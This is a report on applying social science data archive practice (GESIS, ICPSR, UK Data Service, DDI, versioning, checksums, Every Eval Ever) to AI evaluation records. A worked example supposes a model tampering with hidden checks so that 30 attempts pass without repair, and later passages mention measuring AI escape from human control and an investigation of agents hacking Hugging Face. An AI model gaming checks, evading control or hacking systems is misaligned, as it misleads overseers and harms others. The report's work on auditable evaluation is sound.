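# What AI evaluation could borrow from social science data archives

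## What an AI evaluation leaves behind, and what a data archive does

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Developers, government institutes and independent research groups run evaluations to find out, for instance, how well a model writes software, whether it deceives its users, or whether it would give real help to someone planning an attack. People outside these organisations mostly see the results as scores in a report. The scores are based on many more records, which few outsiders can examine, partly because some of the material is dangerous or confidential.

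Social scientists have dealt with a similar difficulty since the 1960s. A survey leads to an article with a few tables, but the data file behind those tables is full of private details about the respondents. Data archives keep such files so that other researchers can find, check and reuse them under conditions that protect the respondents. How much of that practice would suit AI evaluation depends on what an evaluation produces and what an archive does with the material it receives.

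### One run, from test item to published score

In a hypothetical but ordinary evaluation, a laboratory asks a model to repair 200 faulty programs and allows five attempts at each.

The run starts with the test items. Each item here consists of instructions, a faulty program and hidden checks that a correct repair must pass. The laboratory then picks a model version, which a product name may not identify. After METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, staff member Lucas Sato added in a comment that the model was "gpt-5-thinking" and agreed that this would have been good to specify. The laboratory also chooses the settings: the harness (the software that gives the model its test items, records its answers and scores them), any standing instructions, the tools the model may use, and the limits on time and length. Changing any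 of these can change the score.

While the model works, the harness writes a transcript, which is the full record of the run, including prompts, model outputs, visible reasoning, tool calls and their results. Five attempts at each of 200 tasks produce 1,000 transcripts. A grader, which can be a program, a person, or a second AI model with written instructions, then decides whether each attempt succeeded. Each decision is a separate record. The decisions go into the item-level data, which contain the model's answer and score for each test item. The laboratory calculates a total from these data.

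That last step leaves room for judgement. Suppose 620 of the 1,000 attempts pass the hidden checks, a score of 62%, but in 40 of the failed attempts the test server crashed before the model could finish. If the laboratory excludes those 40 attempts, the score becomes 620/960, or 64.6%. Suppose also that in 30 of the passes the model tampered with the checks and never repaired the program. If the laboratory counts these as failures and keeps the crashes in, the score falls to 59%. All three scores describe the same run, and a reader who has only one of them cannot tell which choices produced it.

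When a developer reports an evaluation at all, the public usually gets something like this:

| Record | What usually reaches the public |
|---|---|
| Test items | All of them for an open benchmark, a few samples for a private one |
| Model version | A product name, sometimes the exact version |
| Settings | A short description, sometimes the harness code |
| Transcripts | A few chosen extracts, often none |
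| Grader decisions | The method of grading, seldom the decisions |
| Item-level data | Seldom anything |
| Total score | Nearly always |

Outside evaluators keep much of this closed too. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers evaluating a model can see what the model wrote. METR's agents, the programs that let a model act step by step with tools, are public, but for each evaluation METR makes a secret copy of the agent and analysis code. These precautions make sense for a model that its developer has not announced, but someone who downloads the public agent cannot be sure how closely it matches the version that produced a particular score.

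### What an outsider needs in order to audit

In this report, an evaluation is auditable if an outsider can learn that a record of it exists, check that the record is complete and unaltered, re-score it, and rerun the test. None of this requires publication. The outsider may be an approved researcher working in a locked room, as long as approval does not depend on what the researcher is likely to conclude.

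In AI evaluation, even the existence of a test can be confidential. METR warns its staff that even confirming that they lack access to something gives information away. Archives handle this by keeping the description of a dataset separate from its contents. ICPSR, the large American archive, treats documentation files as public by definition, including those for studies with restricted data.

To check that a set of transcripts is complete, an outsider needs to know how many there should be. In the example there should be 1,000, so an outsider who receives 960 should ask about the other 40. To check for alterations, archivists commonly use a checksum, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file and that changes if anyone edits the file. A checksum only helps if someone records it early and stores it where the producer can't change it. If a laboratory deletes awkward transcripts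 before computing its checksums, the checksums will match the remaining files and won't reveal the deletion.

Re-scoring requires the transcripts, the items with their answers or checks, and the grader's instructions. A researcher could do it without the model, even years after the developer has withdrawn it from use. A rerun requires the model, the harness and the settings, and even then the answers will vary somewhat between runs because models usually generate text partly at random. Social science archives offer little guidance on reruns. Nobody can repeat a 1974 survey with the public of 1974, so archives have concentrated on letting people reanalyse the answers.

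### What an archive adds to storage

A company that keeps its transcripts on its own servers has stored them, but an archive also selects, checks and documents the data it takes in. It is selective because careful work on each dataset costs money. According to the UK Data Service's *About us* page, the Service built an open-source tool, QAMyData, that helps staff check, clean and document numeric data. GESIS, the German archive, keeps questionnaires, method reports and codebooks with the data, and archives in this field share a standard for such descriptions, the Data Documentation Initiative (DDI).

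Preservation means keeping files readable as technology changes. ICPSR began with punch cards and magnetic tape and now delivers most data directly to its members' devices. Archives also control access, which ranges from open download to supervised use. The UK Data Archive's *Information security* page groups these duties under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Integrity there covers the "authenticity, provenance and completeness" of the holdings. Provenance is the documented history of a record: its origin, its custodians and every change made to it.

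The archive's most important feature for auditing is that it is usually a different body from the producer. The producer becomes a depositor, who hands over the data, agrees the conditions of access, and can no longer quietly replace a file. The separation is not absolute, since GESIS also archives large surveys that it runs itself. But nearly all AI evaluation records lack even partial separation, because the organisation that ran the test is also the only one that holds the results.

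GESIS – Leibniz Institute for the Social Sciences dates from 1986 and is based in Mannheim and Cologne. The German federal and state governments fund it jointly and review at least every seven years whether it still merits funding. The Leibniz-Gemeinschaft's *Stellungnahme zu GESIS* (2026), part of the latest review, reports core funding of €30.0 million for 2024, another €11.1 million in project grants, €1.0 million from services, and a staff of 379. The GESIS archive holds data from more than 6,000 studies, and users downloaded survey data about 86,000 times a year between 2022 and 2024. In July 2026, Germany's Science and Humanities Council backed GESIS's plan to archive data from large online platforms and give researchers secure access to the data (GESIS, 2026).

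The UK Data Service grew out of a data bank that the Social Science Research Council set up at the University of Essex in 1967. In *10,000 data collections*, the Service traces the idea to a complaint from the early 1960s that researchers duplicated one another's surveys because they could not find out about them, and that some British data were even on sale in the United States. The data bank became the UK Data Archive, which now leads the partnership behind the Service. The council's successor, the Economic and Social Research Council, created the Service in October 2012 (UK Data Service, *Enabling high-quality social science research*). A £37.5 million grant funds it to 2030, and its catalogue lists over 10,000 collections. Many come from government, which has deposited data with the Archive since the 1970s.

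ICPSR, the Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research, is the oldest of the three. The political scientist Warren E. Miller founded it at the University of Michigan in 1962 to distribute the data of the American National Election Studies. It is funded by university money, members' subscriptions, training fees and grants, according to CRL's *Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR)* profile. According to ICPSR's *History*, it grew from 25 member institutions and $64,300 in revenue in its first year to 823 members, $27.4 million and 162 staff in 2023–24. That year it released or updated 452 studies. Anyone with the right membership can download every file in 8,880 of its studies, some of which are open to the public. Another 2,568, a little over a fifth of the total, contain at least one file that no one can download directly.

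### Four reasons for withholding

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything that bears on its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Contamination and personal data are two further reasons to withhold evaluation records. All four reasons keep records closed, but they call for different restrictions on access.

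Hazardous content is material in an evaluation that could itself help a reader cause serious harm. For example, if a test asks a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous and the model does well, the transcript contains working advice. Limiting who can read the transcript and whether they can take it away helps, which points towards an enclave, a controlled room or computer environment where vetted users can analyse data but not remove it. Deleting names would do nothing to reduce the danger, and waiting a year or two before release would do little.

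Contamination happens when test items get into a model's training data, so that later scores overstate the model's ability. If the laboratory in the earlier example put its 200 tasks and their solutions on an open web page, a program gathering training text could copy them. Researchers can read the items without causing contamination, as long as no copies reach training data. Suitable controls are therefore a login, a ban on using the items for training, and care about which AI services researchers paste them into. Once the laboratory retires the test, it can lift these restrictions and release everything.

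A transcript can contain personal data, for example when an evaluation gives an agent a real employee's mailbox to sort. It then carries disclosure risk, the chance that data reveal something about an identifiable person or organisation. Disclosure risk is the problem that social science archives know best. The laboratory can reduce it by replacing names and addresses before sharing the file. If the remaining details would still identify someone, an archive can keep the file in an enclave and add an output review, in which its staff check any result before it leaves.

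Commercial secrets are harder to handle because the company asking for secrecy also has an interest in the verdict. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Its motive could be business interest, worry about a race between laboratories, or both, and an outsider cannot tell how much each mattered. METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*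 (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was more reassuring on this point. It stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redacted information had mattered to the conclusions.

A statement like that is useful because it shows readers how large the gap is, but they still have to rely on METR's judgement of what mattered.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

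That dependence is more troubling because experts with full access sometimes disagree. In a May review, METR (2026) used non-public material to assess Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that such risks had been low for the models of mid-July, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report, so readers of the redacted public version had less evidence for judging who was right.

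In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should help produce concrete evidence about AI risk and publish as much of it as they can. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, though the essay gives her personal views. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) notes in *Ajeya Cotra* that she also wrote an investigation, with two others, into how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In her view, there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies' claims about safety are too general for anyone to verify or refute. She therefore thinks it is premature to talk of auditing those claims while the field lacks concrete evidence.

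Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn one another's methods in enough detail to try them, which rarely happens in private because sharing with competitors is socially and legally awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could join the debate over safety standards on better terms. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one and present its verdict as independent.

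She concedes that full transparency is not possible, because investigators have limited time and companies will insist on redactions to protect intellectual property. Her team's report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and the code. Outsiders must also trust that evaluators are not "outright lying", but she wants outsiders to be able to form their own view of the difficult scientific judgements.

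Her doubts about verification also apply to the four-part test of auditability. A researcher might re-score every transcript of a benchmark, get exactly the published total, and still not know whether training had only taught the model to do well on that benchmark. Yet her remedy leaves a gap that archives are designed to fill. A published report contains the evidence its authors thought important, and even an honest investigator can leave out a transcript whose significance nobody has noticed yet. *ACROSS THE DECADES*, the UK Data Archive's history of itself, describes how data from one study can later serve "an entirely different study" if someone kept accurate records. To reuse an AI evaluation in this way, a later researcher needs the transcripts themselves, including those the first report didn't quote.

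## GESIS: how a study is described, versioned and preserved

A researcher who obtains the original files of a study may still be unable to use them. A survey data file is mostly a grid of numbers, with a row for each respondent and a column for each answer. A 4 in one column could stand for a region, a political party or a size of town. *Applications of Research Data Management at GESIS Data Archive* (Recker, Zenk-Möltgen and Mauer, 2018) explains that nobody can interpret such numbers without knowing how the respondents were chosen, what they were asked, and how their answers were coded and cleaned.

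The GESIS data archive opened in 1960, before the institute itself existed, as the Central Archive for Empirical Social Research in Cologne. Its collections include the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's long-running survey of public opinion. ICPSR archived the first Eurobarometers, and GESIS began to share the work in the early 1990s. The series is useful to follow from deposit to reuse because GESIS publishes the mistakes that people find in it.

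### Deposit

When a study arrives, GESIS staff check that the files open, use a suitable format and contain no malware. They then compare the data with the documentation to see whether both are complete and consistent, look for anything that could identify respondents, and settle open questions with the depositor. In the service for smaller projects, according to Recker and colleagues, curators often send data back because the depositor has not anonymised them well enough.

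*Digital Preservation Plan* (Recker, 2023) describes three archiving services, which involve different amounts of work. In Archiving Basis, depositors describe their own data in an online form, and a curator makes a basic check before publication. In Archiving Plus, staff check the data intensively, may correct them in consultation with the depositor, and add metadata, which is structured information about who made the data, how and when, and what each field means. Archiving Premium adds standardised labels, further corrections and descriptions of individual variables.

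GESIS also recommends that depositors leave the original data file untouched and make every correction through short scripts, with comments that give the reason for each step. A master script can then repeat the process from the raw data to the published tables. AI evaluators could adopt this practice almost unchanged. In the earlier example of the 200 faulty programs, such a script would show readers how the laboratory had treated the server crashes and the tampered checks.

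Another GESIS practice, letting depositors control access to their data, would work badly for AI evaluation. In the service for smaller projects, depositors could choose open download, download after registration, a delay of up to twelve months, or access only with their permission. The last option reassures a sociologist who fears losing control of years of work, but an AI laboratory could use it to turn away the researchers most likely to criticise its results.

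### What DDI describes

In the 1990s, after about three decades of collecting surveys, archives began to develop DDI, their shared standard for describing data. DDI gives each piece of information a fixed place, so that software can find it and archives can exchange it. It became a formal international standard in 2026, according to the DDI Alliance's *Overview of Current Products*.

A DDI description has several levels. The study level covers the whole survey, including its title, topics, countries, collection dates, investigators, and how respondents were chosen and interviewed. Researchers can use it to decide whether to look at the survey more closely. The file level gives the number of respondents and variables in the data file and the software that can read it. The variable level describes each column, including its name, its codes and what each code means.

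Question wording should be recorded separately because a variable's name can mislead. In Eurobarometer 15, from 1981, one variable is named "vote intention", and for years the codebook gave the wrong question text for Italy. According to a GESIS error list, Italian interviewers asked whether respondents felt closer to one party on a list than to all the others. Someone can feel close to one party and still plan to vote for another. An analyst who trusted the old codebook could have unknowingly compared closeness to a party in Italy with voting plans elsewhere.

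A real variable from the same series shows what the separate fields are for. In Eurobarometer 34.1, the variable "Size of Community" records how large a place the respondent lives in. GESIS published a correction to the Greek categories, and its main contents look like this:

| Field | Entry | What a later user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Study number | ZA1961 | Find the right study in the catalogue |
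| Survey | Eurobarometer 34.1 | Place the data within the series |
| Variable | Size of Community | Look for the same measure in other surveys |
| Country | Greece | Apply the categories that belong to the Greek data |
| Codes and labels | 01: up to 2,000 inhabitants; 02: 2,001–10,000; 03: 10,001–50,000; 04: 50,001–1,000,000; 05: over 1,000,000 | Turn a number in the data into a size of town, and judge how coarse the measure is |
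| Erratum | Earlier documentation was wrong for Greece | Check whether an older copy, or an article based on one, used the wrong labels |

The fourth category puts a town of 60,000 people together with a city of 900,000. A user who knows this will not try to compare the two. According to the correction, the mistakes in categories 04 and 05 in Eurobarometers 35 to 39 were already in the original codebook from INRA, the survey company, and the archive had copied them.

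Descriptions at this level also let researchers follow a question through time. GESIS's *Political, economic and social beliefs* lists the 14 Eurobarometers, from 84.3 to 101.3, that asked whether the respondent's country should help refugees. For repeated questions like this one, GESIS has a table with the study number, the month and year of the interviews, the question number and the variable name, so researchers don't have to search every questionnaire by hand.

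All this depends on archives using the same words. If one archive writes "face-to-face interview" and another writes "personal interview", a search for either term will miss the other archive's studies. Archives prevent this with a controlled vocabulary, which is a list of permitted terms. According to the DDI Alliance, such vocabularies settle both what a field means and how to fill it in. The lists change, so CESSDA, the consortium of European social science data archives, gives each one a version number and raises the first digit when the list's content or meaning changes substantively. Without version numbers, an old entry could appear to use a new definition.

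DDI has two main forms. DDI Codebook describes a finished dataset, while DDI Lifecycle covers the whole course of a study, starting with its design. According to Mills's *DDI Lifecycle*, both forms support catalogue records, lists of variables and data analysis, and Lifecycle also supports designing questionnaires, storing questions for reuse, and making data from different studies comparable. The DDI Alliance's *DDI Specification* encourages newcomers to start with Lifecycle, but the Alliance had to keep maintaining Codebook because many users didn't need the new features and couldn't afford the infrastructure. GESIS builds its catalogue on Codebook and can export the entries in Lifecycle form.

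AI evaluators, who are only starting to agree on formats for their results, could expect the same split. A Codebook-style description would be enough for a single evaluation. A test that a laboratory repeats on every new model is more like the Eurobarometer, where it helps to record each question once and note every later change.

### Versions, errata and DOIs

Even well-described data can contain mistakes, so GESIS needs a way to correct data that people have already used. According to GESIS's *The Eurobarometer Survey Series*, its catalogue entries include a list of errors in the current version, a version history and a DOI. The error list lets GESIS warn users before it has a corrected file.

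Some of the errors are serious. In Eurobarometer 15, two French region codes were swapped, so anyone who mapped the answers would have put people from the Paris region in the surrounding Paris Basin, and the reverse. The archive corrected the copies it sent out after 15 March 1999, almost eighteen years after the Commission published its report on the survey. GESIS also warns that the weights in some Eurobarometer files may be wrong in copies from before 13 April 2007. Weights are multipliers that correct for groups with too many or too few respondents, so a mistake in them can shift every percentage in an article. In both cases, people with an old copy can use the date to check whether they need a new one.

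When GESIS corrects the data file itself, it publishes a new version. In June 2022 it released version 5.0.0 of the 2008 European Values Study, a survey of basic values across Europe. GESIS's *Updates für beide Datensätze des EVS 2008* refers users to a detailed list of the errors corrected. A restricted edition of the same data moved to version 2.0.0 on the same day, and the two releases have separate DOIs.

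Archives differ somewhat on what counts as a new version. Under its *Data Versioning Policy* (2024), the Swiss archive SWISSUbase keeps the same version number when it corrects spelling in a catalogue entry and raises the second digit for a small change. A change that affects what researchers can learn from the data, such as a major correction or addition, raises the first digit and brings a new DOI. ICPSR has a lower threshold and issues a new major version, with a new DOI, whenever staff add or change data or documentation files, or when a new title or principal investigator alters the citation. At GESIS, a change in the second digit can be enough for a new DOI. The catalogue entry for the *German General Social Survey (ALLBUS)* of Allerbeck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2021), which combines the surveys from 1980 to 2018, gives one DOI for version 1.1.0 and lists a second, apparently for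 the previous version.

The exact threshold probably matters less than telling users what changed. The Research Data Alliance (RDA) is an international body that promotes data sharing. Its *Report of the RDA Data Versioning Working Group* draws general principles from a comparison of 39 cases. The report distinguishes a revision, which is any changed copy, from a release, which is a version meant for users. It recommends that producers identify every revision and tell users how significant a change is.

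A DOI is a persistent identifier, a reference that still leads to an item after it has moved. If the archive reorganises its website, it updates the address behind the DOI, and the reference in an old article still works. An article on European values can therefore cite its data as study ZA4800, version 5.0.0, doi:10.4232/1.13841, and a reader can find out whether that version contains a known error. Documentation also needs to identify the exact version of the data it describes. The title page of the codebook by Baumann and Schulz (2015), *ALLBUS 2014*, gives the data version, 2.1.0, and the DOI.

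Two researchers who both report using "version 2" of a dataset may have analysed different files, because archives can number their copies differently. Eurobarometer 93.1, a 2020 survey that covered the COVID-19 pandemic, is available from several archives. One of them, the Italian archive UniData, numbers its own copies 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. According to UniData's *Eurobarometer 93.1* (2021), its version 2.0 contains release 1.2.0 of the original data, and its version 3.0 contains release 2.0.0.

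AI evaluation already has this problem with models. METR's clarification about GPT-5, for example, appeared only in a comment. An archive would correct the record itself, give it a new version number, and keep the old entry visible so anyone who had quoted it could see what changed.

### Keeping files readable

Even the right version is useless if no program can open it decades later. GESIS's *Digital Preservation Policy* (2023) gives a central role to the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), a reference model that preservation specialists in many fields use. OAIS divides the work by what the archive receives, keeps and gives out.

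The producer hands over a submission package. For a Eurobarometer, this might contain a data file in the format of a statistics program, the questionnaires in several languages and a report on the interviews. The archive checks these files, converts the data to a standard format for storage, and adds metadata about content, format and origin. It keeps the result as the archival package. When a researcher asks for the study, the archive produces a dissemination package, such as a file for a current statistics program together with a codebook. As users change their software, the archive can produce new versions of that file from the archival package.

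GESIS calculates a checksum for every file, regularly compares it with the stored value, and keeps copies in different locations. Recker and colleagues note that checksums cannot prevent accidental or deliberate changes, but staff can use them to notice changes quickly and restore the file from a backup. The Austrian archive AUSSDA runs such checks at least once a quarter on all three kinds of package. Kaczmirek and Bischof (2024), in *Preservation fixity checks*, say staff should not change the repository and run the checks on the same day, to lower the risk of human error.

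A checksum cannot detect a mistake that was in the file when it arrived, so an unaltered codebook with the wrong Greek town sizes would have passed every check. The checksum also changes when staff convert a file to a newer format, even if every answer stays the same. GESIS therefore documents each conversion and keeps an audit trail of all the work its curators do on a study, so that later users can tell maintenance from tampering.

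Conversion to newer formats, which archivists call migration, is where the three archiving services differ most. Recker sets out what depositors can expect:

| Deposit | Minimum period | What GESIS does |
|---|---|---|
| Archiving Basis, other file formats | 25 years from publication | Keeps the file intact, with no conversion |
| Archiving Basis, preferred file formats | 25 years from publication | Converts the file if its format is becoming obsolete |
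| Archiving Plus and Premium | Indefinite | Also updates formats and metadata as standards develop, publishes errata and runs a help desk |

A depositor who chooses an unusual format may thus have an intact file in 2050 that nobody can open. Most AI transcripts are plain text and should be easier to keep readable than survey data. A harness is harder to preserve, since it is a program that relies on other programs, which also go out of date. An archive might have to use emulation, in which a new computer imitates an old one.

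After 25 years, GESIS reviews Basis deposits if circumstances change significantly, for example because the law has changed or users can no longer work with the data, but it doesn't delete them automatically. Before then, it removes data only for a serious reason, such as a legal or ethical problem, or because someone has published a copy elsewhere. If it withdraws a study, it leaves a tombstone page at the DOI so that readers can still learn that the data existed. AI developers could do the same with little effort. A laboratory might have good reason to withdraw dangerous transcripts, and a tombstone page would at least keep a public record of the evaluation.

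### What CoreTrustSeal certification examines

Users cannot inspect most of this work, so GESIS has it certified by CoreTrustSeal, a non-profit foundation under Dutch law. CoreTrustSeal's *Application and certification process* describes 16 requirements covering a repository's organisation, data handling, technology and security. The repository first assesses itself in writing. Two reviewers from certified repositories then examine the answers in confidence, and the foundation's board makes the final decision. An applicant pays €3,000 and can submit up to five versions within two years. Repositories renew the certificate about every three years. GESIS has extended its own certificate to all three archiving services.

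Under CoreTrustSeal's *Best Practice for Reviewers* (2026), reviewers judge each written answer together with its links and attachments. They can accept a requirement that the applicant describes as still "in progress", and may ask for a plan and a timetable, so an applicant can be certified before the work is finished.

Recker, Kleemola and L'Hours, who work at GESIS, the Finnish Social Science Data Archive and the UK Data Archive, read 149 successful applications from 2018 to 2022 to test how much they reveal (*Closing Gaps*, 2024). Only 97 linked to a preservation plan, and 22 of the others had still received the top rating for that requirement. In the answers about preservation, 28% mentioned no strategy and another 20% mentioned only keeping the bits intact. Nearly half of the successful applicants were therefore certified without describing, in that answer, any active step to keep their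 files usable.

This probably makes the repositories look worse than they are. The team did not usually follow the links, so it measured what applicants wrote. Some applicants will have done more than they described. The answers also improved over the five years, which may mean reviewers became stricter.

When the team looked for linked evidence, much of it had disappeared from the web. CoreTrustSeal also deletes attachments after approving an application, so someone who wants to know why a repository passed several years ago may find its answers but not the evidence behind them. The team recommended that applicants make this evidence permanently available when they receive the certificate, which seems the least a scheme about long-term preservation could ask.

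Certificates also expire. Dolinar (2025), in *CTS delavnica*, reports that 263 repositories had earned the seal by November 2025, but only 133 had a valid one. Anyone who relies on the seal should check its date.

CoreTrustSeal assesses the repository, not each dataset in it. A certified archive can hold a survey with a badly chosen sample, or a codebook with the wrong question in it. For an archive of AI evaluations, the seal would be some evidence that the archive would look after its transcripts, but it would not show whether a laboratory had removed embarrassing ones before deposit.

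### The cost of curation, and of doing without it

This checking and describing takes time and skilled people. GESIS's *Eurobarometer Data Service* tells users who cannot find the data behind a new Eurobarometer report that there is no definite schedule for delivering the data to the archive or for releasing them. UniData's history for Eurobarometer 93.1 shows updates in February and June 2021 and a third in February 2022, which was still labelled a prerelease. Such a delay is tolerable for research on social change over decades, but much less so in AI, where a developer may have replaced the model before an archivist has finished describing the test.

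The archives' partial answer is to do less for most studies. Recker and colleagues accept that nobody has the resources to preserve everything forever, and don't think it would be desirable anyway. Their service for smaller projects had more than twenty fields, of which only five were compulsory. Its successor, Archiving Basis, is free for researchers (Recker 2023, *The metadata schema of GESIS Archiving Basis*). But when depositors supply little documentation and choose their own formats, the data are less likely to be usable in the long run, and GESIS promises less for them.

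Researchers have to record much of the necessary background while a study is still running, because they may not be able to reconstruct it afterwards. GESIS therefore now offers depositors advice and tools at earlier stages of research. One tool lets them describe a study in a web browser and saves the description in DDI Codebook format. AI laboratories have an advantage because a harness can record settings, times and model versions automatically, but people would still have to write down why they excluded a run or changed a grader's instructions.

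The Eurobarometer releases suggest that an archive can also reduce delay by publishing an early version, marking it as provisional and correcting it later, as long as the version number and DOI make clear which version a researcher used. For AI evaluation, this seems better than waiting for a perfect record, although some people will rely on the early version and never look at the corrections.

Leaving data with the people who produced them also has a less visible drawback. Recker and colleagues describe the risk of "dark data", files that nobody has indexed or stored carefully, so that other researchers hardly know about them and the files eventually disappear. Vines and colleagues (2014), in *The Availability of Research Data Declines Rapidly with Article Age*, tested this by asking biologists for the data behind articles of different ages. The older the article, the less likely the data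 were to be available.

Their study supports early deposit, but it covers only biologists and one kind of data, so the rate of loss may be quite different elsewhere. When an emailed request for data fails, it also isn't always clear whether the file is lost or the author is unwilling or unreachable. An AI company with central servers should lose fewer files by accident than a biologist who stores data on an old laptop. But the company can still delete files deliberately or decline to share them, and depositing a copy with someone else protects against both.

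## Every Eval Ever and OpenEval: shared formats for evaluation results

GESIS can exchange descriptions of surveys with other archives because they all use DDI. AI evaluators have had no equivalent. Each harness writes its results in its own format, and many scores are published only in a PDF, a blog post or a leaderboard (a web page that ranks models). Two projects from 2026 each offer a common format. Every Eval Ever keeps one record for each evaluation run, wherever the result first appeared. OpenEval keeps one entry for each test item, along with different models' answers to it.

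The EvalEval Coalition, a network of researchers in universities, companies and non-profits, launched Every Eval Ever in February 2026. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) counted more than 200,000 results in the project's datastore on 4 May 2026, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The results had arrived in 31 different formats.

### What an Every Eval Ever record contains

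A record is a text file in JSON, a format that both people and programs can read. The schema, which lists the permitted fields, divides the record into five blocks.

The source block identifies who produced the result. One field records whether the contributor copied the score from a paper or leaderboard or took it directly from an evaluation run, and another records the evaluator's relationship to the model. Developers have an interest in high scores, so a reader may want to treat their results differently from an outsider's.

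The model block contains the model's name and how the evaluator accessed it, either through a company's online service or with software on the evaluator's own machines. The name alone isn't enough because the same model can give different answers on different services.

The third block holds the generation settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the stop sequences, which are pieces of text that end an answer. If a setting is unknown, the contributor leaves it out and the record marks it as absent. The software doesn't fill in a default value.

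The results block contains the scores, the range of each measure, whether higher or lower is better and, where available, the statistical uncertainty. Readers need these details to interpret a score, since 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a programming test.

The last block is an optional file with the prompt, the model's answer, the correct answer and the score for each item. For an agent, the file can hold the full transcript of messages and tool calls. The main record lists the file's checksum and number of rows.

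Few of these fields are required, because Batzner and colleagues wanted to include existing results and a strict standard would have excluded many of them. GESIS made a similar compromise in its service for smaller projects. With so few required fields, many records contain little beyond a name and a score. Averaged across the 31 formats, 100% of records name the model, but only 23% give the temperature and 27% the service that ran the model. The service is unknown or missing for 98% of individual results, because the largest sources seldom report it.

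### Converters, validation and corrections

Few evaluators would fill in such a record by hand, so the project provides converters for three widely used harnesses: Stanford's HELM, EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect.

The Inspect converter automatically copies the start time, dataset, model and settings from an Inspect log. It also copies the list of tools, the limits on the run and, if a second model graded the answers, that model's name and instructions. It turns each sample into a row of item-level data that includes the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process), the reason the model stopped and any error message. An outsider who wants to re-score an evaluation needs most of this information, and Inspect has usually saved it already.

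When a contributor submits a record, software checks that the required fields are present, that each value has the right type, and that every file listed in the record exists. It also warns about likely duplicates. A maintainer then reviews the submission. These checks catch badly formed records, but they would not catch a false score in a well-formed one.

Accepted records are immutable, so nobody may change a score that other researchers could already have used. To correct a small mistake, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one stays, with a link to its replacement. If the source data were faulty, maintainers mark the record as retracted and give a brief reason, but do not delete it. These rules resemble the GESIS version history and tombstone page. Batzner and colleagues present the procedure as a proposal, because nobody had yet disputed a record.

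The proposal includes a hypothetical dispute. An agent's developers complain that a leaderboard tested it with an outdated harness, and another contributor wants to keep the leaderboard's score because it was the public result at the time. Maintainers would keep the record, mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developers to submit a new result, without deciding which run was correct.

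### Why LLaMA 65B scored both 63.7 and 48.8

The best-known case for such records came in 2023, before the project began. Users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. The test was MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 fields.

For Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, staff ran three versions of the test code on the same models. They found that each version had its own idea of what counts as an answer:

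| | Original MMLU code | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness, January 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as the model's answer | Whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model finds most probable | The text the model would actually write, which must be the right letter | Whichever full answer, letter and text together, the model finds most probable |
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |

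The prompts also differed. The LM Evaluation Harness left out the opening line that gave the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options. Hugging Face did not measure how much of the gap came from the prompts and how much from the scoring. But the choice of code changed the ranking. LLaMA beat Falcon by 6.6 points in HELM and lost to it by 3.9 points in the LM Evaluation Harness.

Both LLaMA scores are valid records in Every Eval Ever. The evaluation library field explains the gap between them because it contains the harness's name and version. The version is necessary because volunteers updated the LM Evaluation Harness to match the original code soon after the investigation began, so two records that name this harness could differ by about fifteen points. The prompt template also helps, and the item-level file has a field for how the harness extracted each answer. If someone later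 submits a third score without naming a harness, the software accepts it with a warning, and researchers can exclude it from comparisons that depend on the harness.

This metadata can explain why results disagree, but it can't show which method is best. Hugging Face pointed out that a harness that scores only the four answer letters may help weak models, which might otherwise have written something else.

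Sometimes there is no published explanation for why two scores differ. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gives the example of Google's Gemini paper, which reported 71.8% on MMLU where outside researchers got 65.22%. Both put five worked examples in the prompt. According to Stanford CRFM, many developers' papers describe their prompts in too little detail for anyone else to recreate them. A shared format would put the two scores side by side, but the developer would still have to supply the prompt.

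### Four analyses of the pooled records

Batzner and colleagues tried out the collection on four problems, including the cost of AI agents. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and work in steps. On the benchmark CocoaBench, the scaffolds Codex and OpenClaw both reached 45.1% with the model GPT-5.4, but the full test cost $111 with Codex and $166 with OpenClaw. On CORE-Bench Hard, the better scaffold depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in Claude Code and 42.2% in the scaffold CORE-Agent, while the older Opus 4.1 did better in CORE-Agent, with 51.1% against 42.2%. A leaderboard that listed only the model would not show these differences in cost and score.

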